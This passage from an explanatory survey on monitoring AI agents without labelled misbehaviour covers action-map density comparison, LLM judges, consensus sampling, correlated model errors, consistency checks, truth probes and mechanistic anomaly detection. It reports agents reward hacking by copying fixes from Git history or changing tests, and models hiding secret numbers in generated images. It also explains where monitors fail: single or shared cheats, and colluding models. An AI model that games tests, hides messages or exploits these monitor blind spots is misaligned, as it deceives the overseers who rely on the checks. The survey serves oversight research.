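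This result comes from one action and one judge, and other results are mixed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that language models were highly effective at detecting unambiguous *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that saw only the task, the agent's run and the result was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A transcript shows what the agent tried but may not show whether the trick affected the score. A human reviewer who reads actions on Hodoscope's map has the same difficulty. On Commit0, the best evidence of cheating was the fall in scores after the repair.

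Zhong and colleagues also tried giving judges what they had learned from the map. They picked six examples of cheating on ImpossibleBench, commented on most of them, and added the examples and comments to the instructions for four models that judged whole runs from the same benchmark. The original instructions already told the judges to look for cheating and never to accept changes to the tests.

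| Judge | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with extended reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 |

The examples helped the two weakest judges but hurt the strongest. At a 5% false positive rate, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of cheating runs without the examples and 58% with them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have led it to look mainly for those tricks and miss others, but they did not try different examples or a different number of them.

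### Single acts and combinations of acts

A bad action that happens only once is hard to see on the map. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes HackBench, a collection of 169 runs in which research agents cheat, most of them made by inserting cheats into real runs. The median run contains 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands is one. These single commands could still form a cluster if many runs contained the same cheat, but a cheat that appeared in only one run would be one point among thousands. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their tool may not reveal such a cheat.

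Hodoscope also treats each action separately. When the invoice agent splits an $18,000 bill into two payments of $9,000, each payment would get a summary like "Pay a supplier" and look ordinary. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) addresses the related problem of evidence spread over several runs. In its example, somebody asks a model for a script that encrypts files in one conversation and for a web page that demands a ransom in another. The paper's system, Meerkat, groups similar runs and has an AI agent search the groups for sets of runs that break a rule together. Somebody has to write the rule first, so Meerkat lacks the main advantage of unsupervised monitoring.

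### Misbehaviour that every group shares

Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare, and it reveals nothing if they all misbehave in the same way. If agents B and C also spent 12% of their actions on surcharge payments, the density difference would be zero for all three. The reviewer would then have to rely on the density of each agent's own actions, which worked much less well on ImpossibleBench.

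Models from different developers can find the same loophole, so shared misbehaviour is a realistic worry. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that most reward hacking in its tests of coding agents relied on the public web or a project's history. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the official fix on the website GitHub and reproduced it, while in another Composer 2.5 found the fix in the Git history and applied it directly. Both models copied an existing fix, which is the same kind of cheating, but their actions would probably lie in different places on Hodoscope's map, and each might stand out for its own model.

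When every model might share a fault, an overseer can compare one model's results across tasks instead of comparing models. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model in training that gained 20% on one coding benchmark over a weekend, with no similar gain on others. The mismatch made the company's researchers suspicious, and they found that the model had been taking solutions from the Git history. The comparison worked because the other benchmarks didn't have the same loophole.

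## Using agreement among several models

Hodoscope's density differences direct a reviewer to actions that agents have already taken. An overseer can also compare models before releasing an answer, and withhold any answer that only one of them was likely to give. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes an algorithm for this and proves a limit on how often it lets bad answers through. The algorithm is meant for faults that nobody can find by inspecting the output. For example, a model can hide a credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture so well that no practical inspection would reveal it.

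Comparing probabilities across models may reveal a secret that one model has hidden in a picture. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A picture's probability can be calculated the same way if the model builds pictures out of tokens. A model that is encoding a secret gives its own picture a far higher probability than an ordinary model would. If several models were about equally likely to produce a picture, it probably does not contain one model's secret.

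### The algorithm

Consensus sampling needs three numbers: k, the number of models; s, the number of them that the overseer assumes are safe; and R, the maximum number of rounds. For each prompt, the steps are:

1. Choose one of the k models at random and have it generate an answer, y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and sort these from smallest to largest.
3. Return y with probability α(y), the average of the s smallest divided by the average of all k.
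4. Otherwise discard y and start another round. After R rounds without success, abstain, which means returning no answer.

If p₍ᵢ₎(y) is the i-th smallest probability that any model gives to y, the acceptance ratio is

α(y) = [(1/s) Σ_{i≤s} p₍ᵢ₎(y)] / [(1/k) Σ_{i≤k} p₍ᵢ₎(y)]

The ratio is 1 if all the models give y the same probability. It is 0 if at least s of them would never produce y.

Suppose three models decide what to do about an invoice with a fuel surcharge. They can pay the invoice without the surcharge (*a*), query the surcharge (*b*), or pay in full (*u*). The overseer assumes that two of the models are safe but doesn't know which.

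| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of two smallest | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| *b* | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| *u* | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Each round proposes *a* with probability 0.4 and accepts it three times out of four, so it returns *a* with probability 0.3. It returns *b* with probability 0.2 and never returns *u*. So 60% of accepted answers are *a* and 40% are *b*. Half of all rounds return nothing, so the algorithm abstains after three rounds with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. Using a randomly chosen model's answer would mean paying the surcharge 30% of the time.

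Now suppose that model 2 has the same fault as model 3, with the same probabilities. The average of the two smallest probabilities becomes 0.1 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 0.45 for *u*, so *u* makes up 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, of accepted answers. A randomly chosen model would pay the surcharge only 60% of the time. Requiring consensus therefore makes the fault more common when most of the models share it.

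### A guarantee for any set of unsafe answers

Let U be any set of answers, and call the probability that a model's answer falls in U that model's *risk*. Kalai and colleagues prove that the algorithm's own risk, q(U), satisfies

q(U) ≤ R · (1/s) Σ_{i≤s} p₍ᵢ₎(U)

where p₍ᵢ₎(U) is the i-th smallest of the models' risks. In words, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If two of three models each have a risk of one in a million, then three rounds of consensus sampling have a risk of at most three in a million, whatever the third model does.

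The proof starts with the probability of returning y in a given round, which is the probability of proposing y times the acceptance ratio. The probability of proposing y is its average probability over all k models. The average over all k cancels, leaving the average of the s smallest probabilities for y. Over R rounds, the probability of returning y is at most R times this average. The average of the s smallest probabilities cannot exceed the average over any s models, including the s with the lowest risk. Adding up these bounds over every y in U gives the theorem.

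The algorithm never uses U, and the inequality holds for each answer, so it also holds for any collection of answers, including one that somebody draws up a year later. Two overseers who disagree about the surcharge can both apply the inequality to the first example. For the one who thinks *u* is wrong, models 1 and 2 have no risk, so the algorithm has none. For the one who thinks *a* and *b* are wrong, the two safest models have risks of 0.1 and 1, and the bound for three rounds is 1.65. This bound holds but is uninformative, because a probability can't exceed 1.

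The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that s of the models already behave well. Choosing s requires a judgement about the models, though a much less detailed one than writing a list of forbidden answers. The theorem also covers only faults within a single answer, so it does not protect against split payments. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover harms that arise over several interactions.

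### Tests with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on images using the model Janus-Pro-7B and 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources generated pictures normally. The third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture, and a decoder with the key recovered the number every time. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did, though with only 30 prompts the true rate could be as high as 12%. The algorithm abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

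Kalai and colleagues call this a sanity check, and the conditions were easy. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, while the third gave its own picture a probability of 1 and every other picture 0. Half of all rounds should then succeed, and roughly half did.

The other experiment used random 64-bit strings, with secrets of 1 to 16 bits hidden in the strings from one source. The algorithm suppressed long secrets much better than short ones. A one-bit secret turns up by chance in about half of all ordinary strings, so the ordinary sources also give those strings a high probability. The same would apply to a surcharge that every model often pays.

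The theorem also shows that a dishonest model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer. With three rounds this is 2 bits, far less than the 67 needed for the card number. But the limit applies to each answer, so it would not rule out leaking the whole number over 34 answers.

### Overlap and the cost of abstaining

An algorithm that always abstained would satisfy the theorem but would be useless. Consensus sampling is useful only if the safe models give similar probabilities to the same answers. Their *overlap* is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives to that answer. Models 1 and 2 in the first example have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.9. If two of three models are safe and overlap by only 0.2, Kalai and colleagues show that the probability of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. Getting that bound below 5% takes 29 rounds, which raises the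 bound on risk to 29 times the safe models' average.

Long answers make overlap very small. Suppose two models write the same letter to a supplier, and whenever there are two ways to phrase something, one model picks the first with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The overlap is 0.8 for a single choice, about 0.16 for 50 independent choices, and below 0.01 for 200, even though the letters mean the same thing. Real models may overlap somewhat more, because a model that starts a letter in a certain style tends to continue in it. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even models trained in the same way had little overlap. The method seems better suited to short decisions, such as whether to pay or hold an invoice. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having large models pass brief hints to a small, trusted model that writes the final text,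 but they have not tested this.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for letting unsafe models collude by giving good answers very low probabilities. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always returns an answer. It keeps every rejected answer along with its acceptance ratio. If all R rounds fail, it takes the rejected answers with the highest ratios, up to s of them, and for each one adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models give it. It then returns the answer with the largest total.

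In the first example, this rule would make Reliable Consensus Sampling pay the surcharge about 8% of the time, where the original never would. All three rounds fail 12.5% of the time, and in about 65% of those cases at least two of the three rejected answers are *u*. One of them then reaches the final comparison and wins, because model 3 gives it a probability of 0.9. The guarantee for Reliable Consensus Sampling has an extra term to allow for this, which shrinks as R grows.

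The paper reports much better safety than the original, but its "safe rate" is the share of requests that end with an answer from a safe model, so an abstention counts against it. These are the averages over its three kinds of test:

| Outcome | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 12.6% | 77.4% |
| No answer | 75.8% | 0% |
| Answer from an unsafe model (the remainder) | 11.7% | 22.6% |

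The new method gave far more answers from safe models, but it also gave about twice as many from unsafe ones, which were simulated by distorting the safe models' probabilities. That may be a good trade for a chatbot, but for an overseer who wants to detect deviations, the abstentions are the useful part, because they show that the models disagreed and that somebody should investigate.

### Whether separate systems make separate mistakes

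Engineers who want reliable software have long hoped that separately written programs would fail on different inputs. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on only one in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether failures are independent in practice. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals call for launching an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

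Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make the same mistakes there even when they work alone. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

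In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents built on models from several companies. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle will contain them.

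Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times on average. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single programs' failures, and without it their average would have been about 173. Voting is good at removing a fault that only one program has. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, probably because at least two of its members shared a mistake.

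Results on a wider range of coding problems are less encouraging. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems. In 65.9% of pairs, the two programs failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share was 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so an overseer who runs one model with three different prompts should not count it as three models.

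Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice results from two public collections. In one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

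This last result seems to conflict with that of Nogueira and colleagues, who found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, but the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues looked at whether programs failed the same tests, while Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong answer two models chose when both failed. Strong models may rarely fail together but choose the same plausible wrong answer when they do. Some of their shared "errors" could also be correct answers that the answer key wrongly marks as incorrect.

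Comparing models with random choice overstates how closely their errors are linked, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating how tempting each option was from the answers of other models. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, shared wrong answers were still more common than chance would explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average was 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the pairs whose writing was least alike. They measured likeness by how much space a computer saves by compressing two models' replies together, after correcting for how often each character occurs. Differences in the replies' meaning hardly predicted shared errors. An overseer could use the compression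 measure to choose models for a vote, but nobody has yet shown that this would improve the vote.

The theorem about consensus sampling still holds when models share errors, because it does not assume that they err independently. But shared errors make it less likely that s of the models are safe. How much this matters depends on the fault. To defeat the theorem's guarantee with a hidden trigger, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models, which may be difficult. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to help less against prompts that trick models into ignoring their restrictions, which often work on many models at once.

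### When the dissenter is right

If only model 3 in the first example had the information that the supplier's contract now allows the surcharge, consensus sampling would still return the same answers. The probabilities show that model 3 differs from the others, but not whether it has deviated from what the company wants. Kalai and colleagues accept that their method may throw away the best answer, because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one".

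Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. If an overseer used such a grader to look for deviant models, the better models would look worse than they are.

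Disagreement can still be a good reason to stop. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, on which two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish State Railways also used pairs of programs, and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. Neither system had to work out which program was wrong, because its engineers had already decided what would be safe if the two disagreed. Likewise, if a company's models disagree about an invoice, the company could hold it until somebody has read the contract.

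## Checking a system's answers against each other

A company with only one model can still look for contradictions among that model's answers, much as Engler and colleagues looked for them in the Linux code.

### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave such checks a general form. Let f be the model and x₁, x₂, … its inputs. P is a relation between inputs that people can verify, and Q is a relation that must then hold between the true answers. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

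P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If the correct answers to several questions must satisfy some relation and a model's answers violate it, at least one of those answers is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct ones. For example, a team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

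Software testers call this *metamorphic testing*. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing*, partly to address the problem Weyuker had described, that some programs have no oracle. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two towns on a large map. Proving that no shorter route exists is hard, but a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. If no road is one-way, the distance must stay the same. The tester can also pick a town along the route and check that the distance from the start to that town plus the distance from there to the destination equals the total. Passing both tests doesn't prove that the distances are right, because a program that doubled every distance would also pass.

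With probabilities, a contradiction also has a size. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a supplier will go bankrupt this year and, when asked separately, 0.5 that it will not. If the true probability of bankruptcy is p, the two errors add up to

|0.7 − p| + |0.5 − (1 − p)| = |0.7 − p| + |p − 0.5| ≥ 0.2

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a supplier will go bankrupt and 0.5 that it will not. These add up to 1.2, when they should add up to 1. A bettor who could sell tickets at matching prices would charge $0.70 for one that pays $1 if the supplier goes bankrupt and $0.50 for one that pays $1 if it does not. She would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 in either case, for a profit of $0.20.

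The check does not show which answer is wrong. If p is 0.5, all the error is in the 0.7. If p is 0.7, all of it is in the 0.5, and if p is 0.1, both answers are badly off. Removing the contradiction can also make one of the answers worse. Changing the answers to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers their combined squared error by 0.02 whether or not the supplier goes bankrupt, but if it does, 0.7 was a better answer than 0.6 to the question the overseer probably cared about.

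### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues tried their checks on three tasks in which people cannot easily grade single answers, including chess. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person and scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling cannot change who is winning, yet it changed Leela's score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 random positions. Playing the only legal move changed the score by that much in 0.05% of 400,000 positions from a database of games. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures only three- to sevenfold. An evolutionary algorithm that looked for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many large failures as random search did, so a low failure rate on random tests can be misleading.

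The second task was forecasting by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The table shows the share of tests in which the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question leaves the answer unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals never fall and records never worsen over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
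| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large violations on the rewording check. Fixing one kind of inconsistency may not fix the others. Telling GPT-4 to come up with the opposite question and answer both together cut its negation failures to 2.9%, but its rewording failures rose to 17.3%.

In the legal task, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then to versions of the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record.

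### Newer forecasters

These are old models. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the tests to ten checks and newer models, and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee. Their bettor trades in a market that moves its prices as she trades, so she gains less than in the simple example. If the model gives a to an event and b to its negation, her profit is

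V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a system gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, V is about 0.043. Paleka and colleagues counted a test as failed when V was at least 0.01, approximately the value for 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also misses 1 by 0.1, but its V is about 0.057 because an error of the same size raises V more near 0 or 1. At the 0.01 threshold, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of negation tests and 56% of rewording tests on questions from prediction markets.

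Paleka and colleagues also asked whether consistent forecasters are accurate. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0). Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities correlated strongly with worse Brier scores, at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check was a poor guide to accuracy. They tested few forecasters, and they acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster that answered 50% to everything would pass seven of the ten checks. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

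Contradictions persist in more recent systems. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster that combines GPT-5.1 with web search. Its average squared error on negation was 0.047, about what it would be if every pair of answers added up to 1.22. Yuan and colleagues then tried several repairs:

| Repair | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations where probabilities should add up to 1 |
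|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate runs | −6.6% | −41.5% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86.1% |

The two repairs that removed every contradiction helped accuracy least. The trained model's advantage came largely from reading the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A contradiction seems most useful as a reason to go back to the evidence, and an overseer should probably treat it that way.

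*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested showed excellent consistency in the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes and chains of implication. This is probably because those outcomes belonged to a single event, so a model could consider them together, whereas Yuan and colleagues' forecaster answered each question separately. An overseer is therefore more likely to find contradictions by asking related questions in separate conversations.

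### Contrast-consistent search

Consistency can also serve to find out what a model represents as true, which may differ from what it says. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS) for this. It takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one answering yes and one answering no. It records the model's activations for each, and subtracts the average for all the yes texts or all the no texts, so that the word itself matters less. It then trains a *probe*, a small formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, to be read as the probability that the text is true. The probe never sees a correct answer. If p⁺ is its number for the yes text and p⁻ its number for the no text, training minimises the average over all questions of

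L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 every time, so the other term lowers the loss when one of the numbers is small. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Swapping the numbers to 0.2 and 0.9 also gives 0.05, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the more accurate one, which requires some correct answers. They point out that statements joined by "and" could in principle settle it instead. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. Swapping all three labels would make "A and B" true but A false, which is impossible.

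Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested misleading prompts, which put wrongly answered questions before the real one. These lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the accuracy of CCS. If a probe tracked what a model represents as true, an overseer could flag any answer that contradicted it.

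Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss cannot guarantee this. Suppose h is any property that a question either has (1) or lacks (0), such as containing the word "Tuesday". A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the squared bracket zero. One of its two outputs is always 0, so the other term is zero too. The probe therefore has the best possible loss, even though it detects only h.

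The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took film reviews that a probe could sort into positive and negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs the CCS probe sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice instead, the probes predicted her opinion. (They concede that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer in the text.)

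Burns argued that few features of a model would be as consistent as truth, so people could list the candidates and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs may be consistent. A supplier's salesman and a cautious accountant could read the same contract and form two consistent sets of opinions about surcharges, and the loss has no term that favours the accountant's.

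### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to answer this objection by requiring more than logical consistency. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), has a model label a set of claims as true or false, and looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. It tries to maximise

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

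Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, I(D) is the number of contradictions, and α is a weight. Wen and colleagues illustrate the formula with two claims, each paired with its reverse: that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. Logic requires only that the claims in each pair get opposite labels, so someone could prefer honesty and also prefer hacking the tests. But under the model's probabilities, a preference for honesty makes a preference for correct code more likely. If the model gives each of the four labels in a set a probability of 0.9 given the other three, the logarithms sum to about −0.4. If it gives each label in another set a probability of 0.5, they sum to about −2.8. ICM chooses the first set because its sum is higher.

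The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds likeliest, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the change only if U rises. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the resulting labels:

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | With human-made or official labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting correct solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
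| Telling truths from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

They also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with feedback learned from ICM labels and the other with feedback learned from human labels. The two scored about equally on average, but the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

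ICM depends on the model having already learned the concept the overseer wants from human text in pretraining. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't favour mentions of the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that this kind of self-training succeeds when the model's prior already approximates the process that produced the data.

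Mutual predictability does not seem to have answered Farquhar and colleagues' objection either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including CCS and a method related to ICM that takes less compute. Most methods sorted a collection of public statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. The researchers also used training sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe computer commands, which is closer to an overseer's situation than the usual even split. No method did reliably well across the tests.

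### Consistent and wrong

Consistency checks find errors that conflict with a system's other answers, so they can miss systematic errors. If the true probability of the supplier's bankruptcy is 0.7, a model that answers 0.7 for bankruptcy and 0.5 for no bankruptcy has a total error of 0.2, but it fails the check because its answers don't sum to 1. A model that answers 0.1 and 0.9 passes with a total error of 1.2. Similarly, an invoice agent that has misread the contract can say that surcharges are allowed, deny that they are forbidden, and pay every one.

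Asking more questions makes such errors harder to keep consistent, because the agent's belief about surcharges also has to fit its answers about particular clauses, earlier invoices and what the supplier may claim in a dispute. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is difficult without a consistent picture of the world. That seems right, but the picture can still be false, particularly if the agent learned it from years of invoices that nobody had challenged.

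Training a model to be consistent can also weaken the test. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their measure might learn to satisfy it without forecasting any better. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes *Scientist AI*, a proposal from the organisation LawZero for a predictor whose training penalises inconsistent probabilities. Such a predictor may be more useful, but passing a consistency check would be weaker evidence that it is right. Training on actual outcomes looks safer, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which it reduced consistency violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark.

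### Consistency of values

Preferences can contradict each other too. Suppose the invoice agent would rather pay supplier A before B, B before C, and C before A. Whichever supplier is first, the agent would prefer another. If it would pay $1 for each change, then after three changes the original supplier is first again and the agent has spent $3. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing AI decisions for such cycles, by analogy with their bettor.

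Inconsistency is weaker evidence of error in preferences than in factual claims. If two factual claims contradict each other, at least one is false. If an agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, it has no single ranking of the suppliers, but this doesn't show that any one of its choices was wrong. The agent may also have noticed something the tester left out. If it favours C over A only when A has already been paid that month, the cycle disappears once the tester describes the options fully. Somebody has to make a value judgement about which differences between options are allowed to matter.

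The bail test needed such a judgement. Fluri and colleagues assumed that a worse criminal record should never help a suspect get bail. Hardly anyone would object to this premise, but it comes from ideas about what bail is for, not from logic. It specifies only a small part of the standard, and is much easier to agree on than a full theory of when to grant bail.

Without a premise of that kind, a consistency check cannot distinguish good values from their exact opposite. Burns and colleagues could hope to tell the two ends of their scale apart because swapping every true and false label breaks the logic of "and", but a preference ranking stays consistent when it is reversed. If an agent prefers honesty to evasion and evasion to fraud, the reversed agent prefers fraud to evasion and evasion to honesty, and neither ranking contains a cycle. The reversed agent also satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's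 standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty whenever the original does. An agent that satisfies these axioms acts as if it were maximising the average value of some numerical score, and an agent with every preference reversed acts as if it were maximising the negative of that score.

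## Asking whether an output arises for the usual reason

Suppose the invoice agent approves a payment when the file contains a signed delivery note. Usually the note is there because the goods arrived. If a supplier forges one, the approval looks like any other, and the agent's answers about the invoice may still be consistent. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is an attempt to tell the two approvals apart without anyone first describing a bad reason. The detector learns how a system usually arrives at an output and flags cases where the same output arises another way. Paul Christiano set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of aligning AI with human intentions.

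### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. An overseer could use these predictions to choose a security plan after which the cameras will still show the diamond. But the images will look the same if a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake or hangs a photograph in front of each lens. To predict the images in such a case, the model probably has to represent the theft somewhere in its activations, yet its output is the same as if the diamond were safe. ARC calls the problem of getting a model to report such information *eliciting latent knowledge*, the "ELK" of the title.

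Suppose the trusted data contain only cases in which the diamond really stayed. The predictions in those cases have a very specific pattern, with millions of pixels forming the same stone from several angles in every frame. If the model simulates physics, the explanation for this pattern might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. When a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the arrangement does change. The usual explanation then fails, and the images match only because the thief copied the stone's appearance. Christiano argues that the explanation would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement.

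An explanation in this sense has to show how the model's parameters turn inputs into predictions. The fact that training rewarded accurate predictions would not help, because it is equally true of the cases with a theft.

### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

Let f combine the model with some property of its output, so that f(x) is 1 if the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera in situation x, and 0 if it does not. D is the trusted data and E_D[f] is the average of f over D. For a new input x*, the output departs from its average by

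f(x*) − E_D[f]

A detector has to estimate how much of this difference comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on D. Suppose the diamond appears in 80% of the trusted cases and is missing from the rest because its owner is wearing it. If the model predicts that the diamond will appear tonight, the difference is 0.2. The usual mechanism accounts for all of that difference if the owner has left the diamond in place, and for none of it if there is a photograph in front of the lens.

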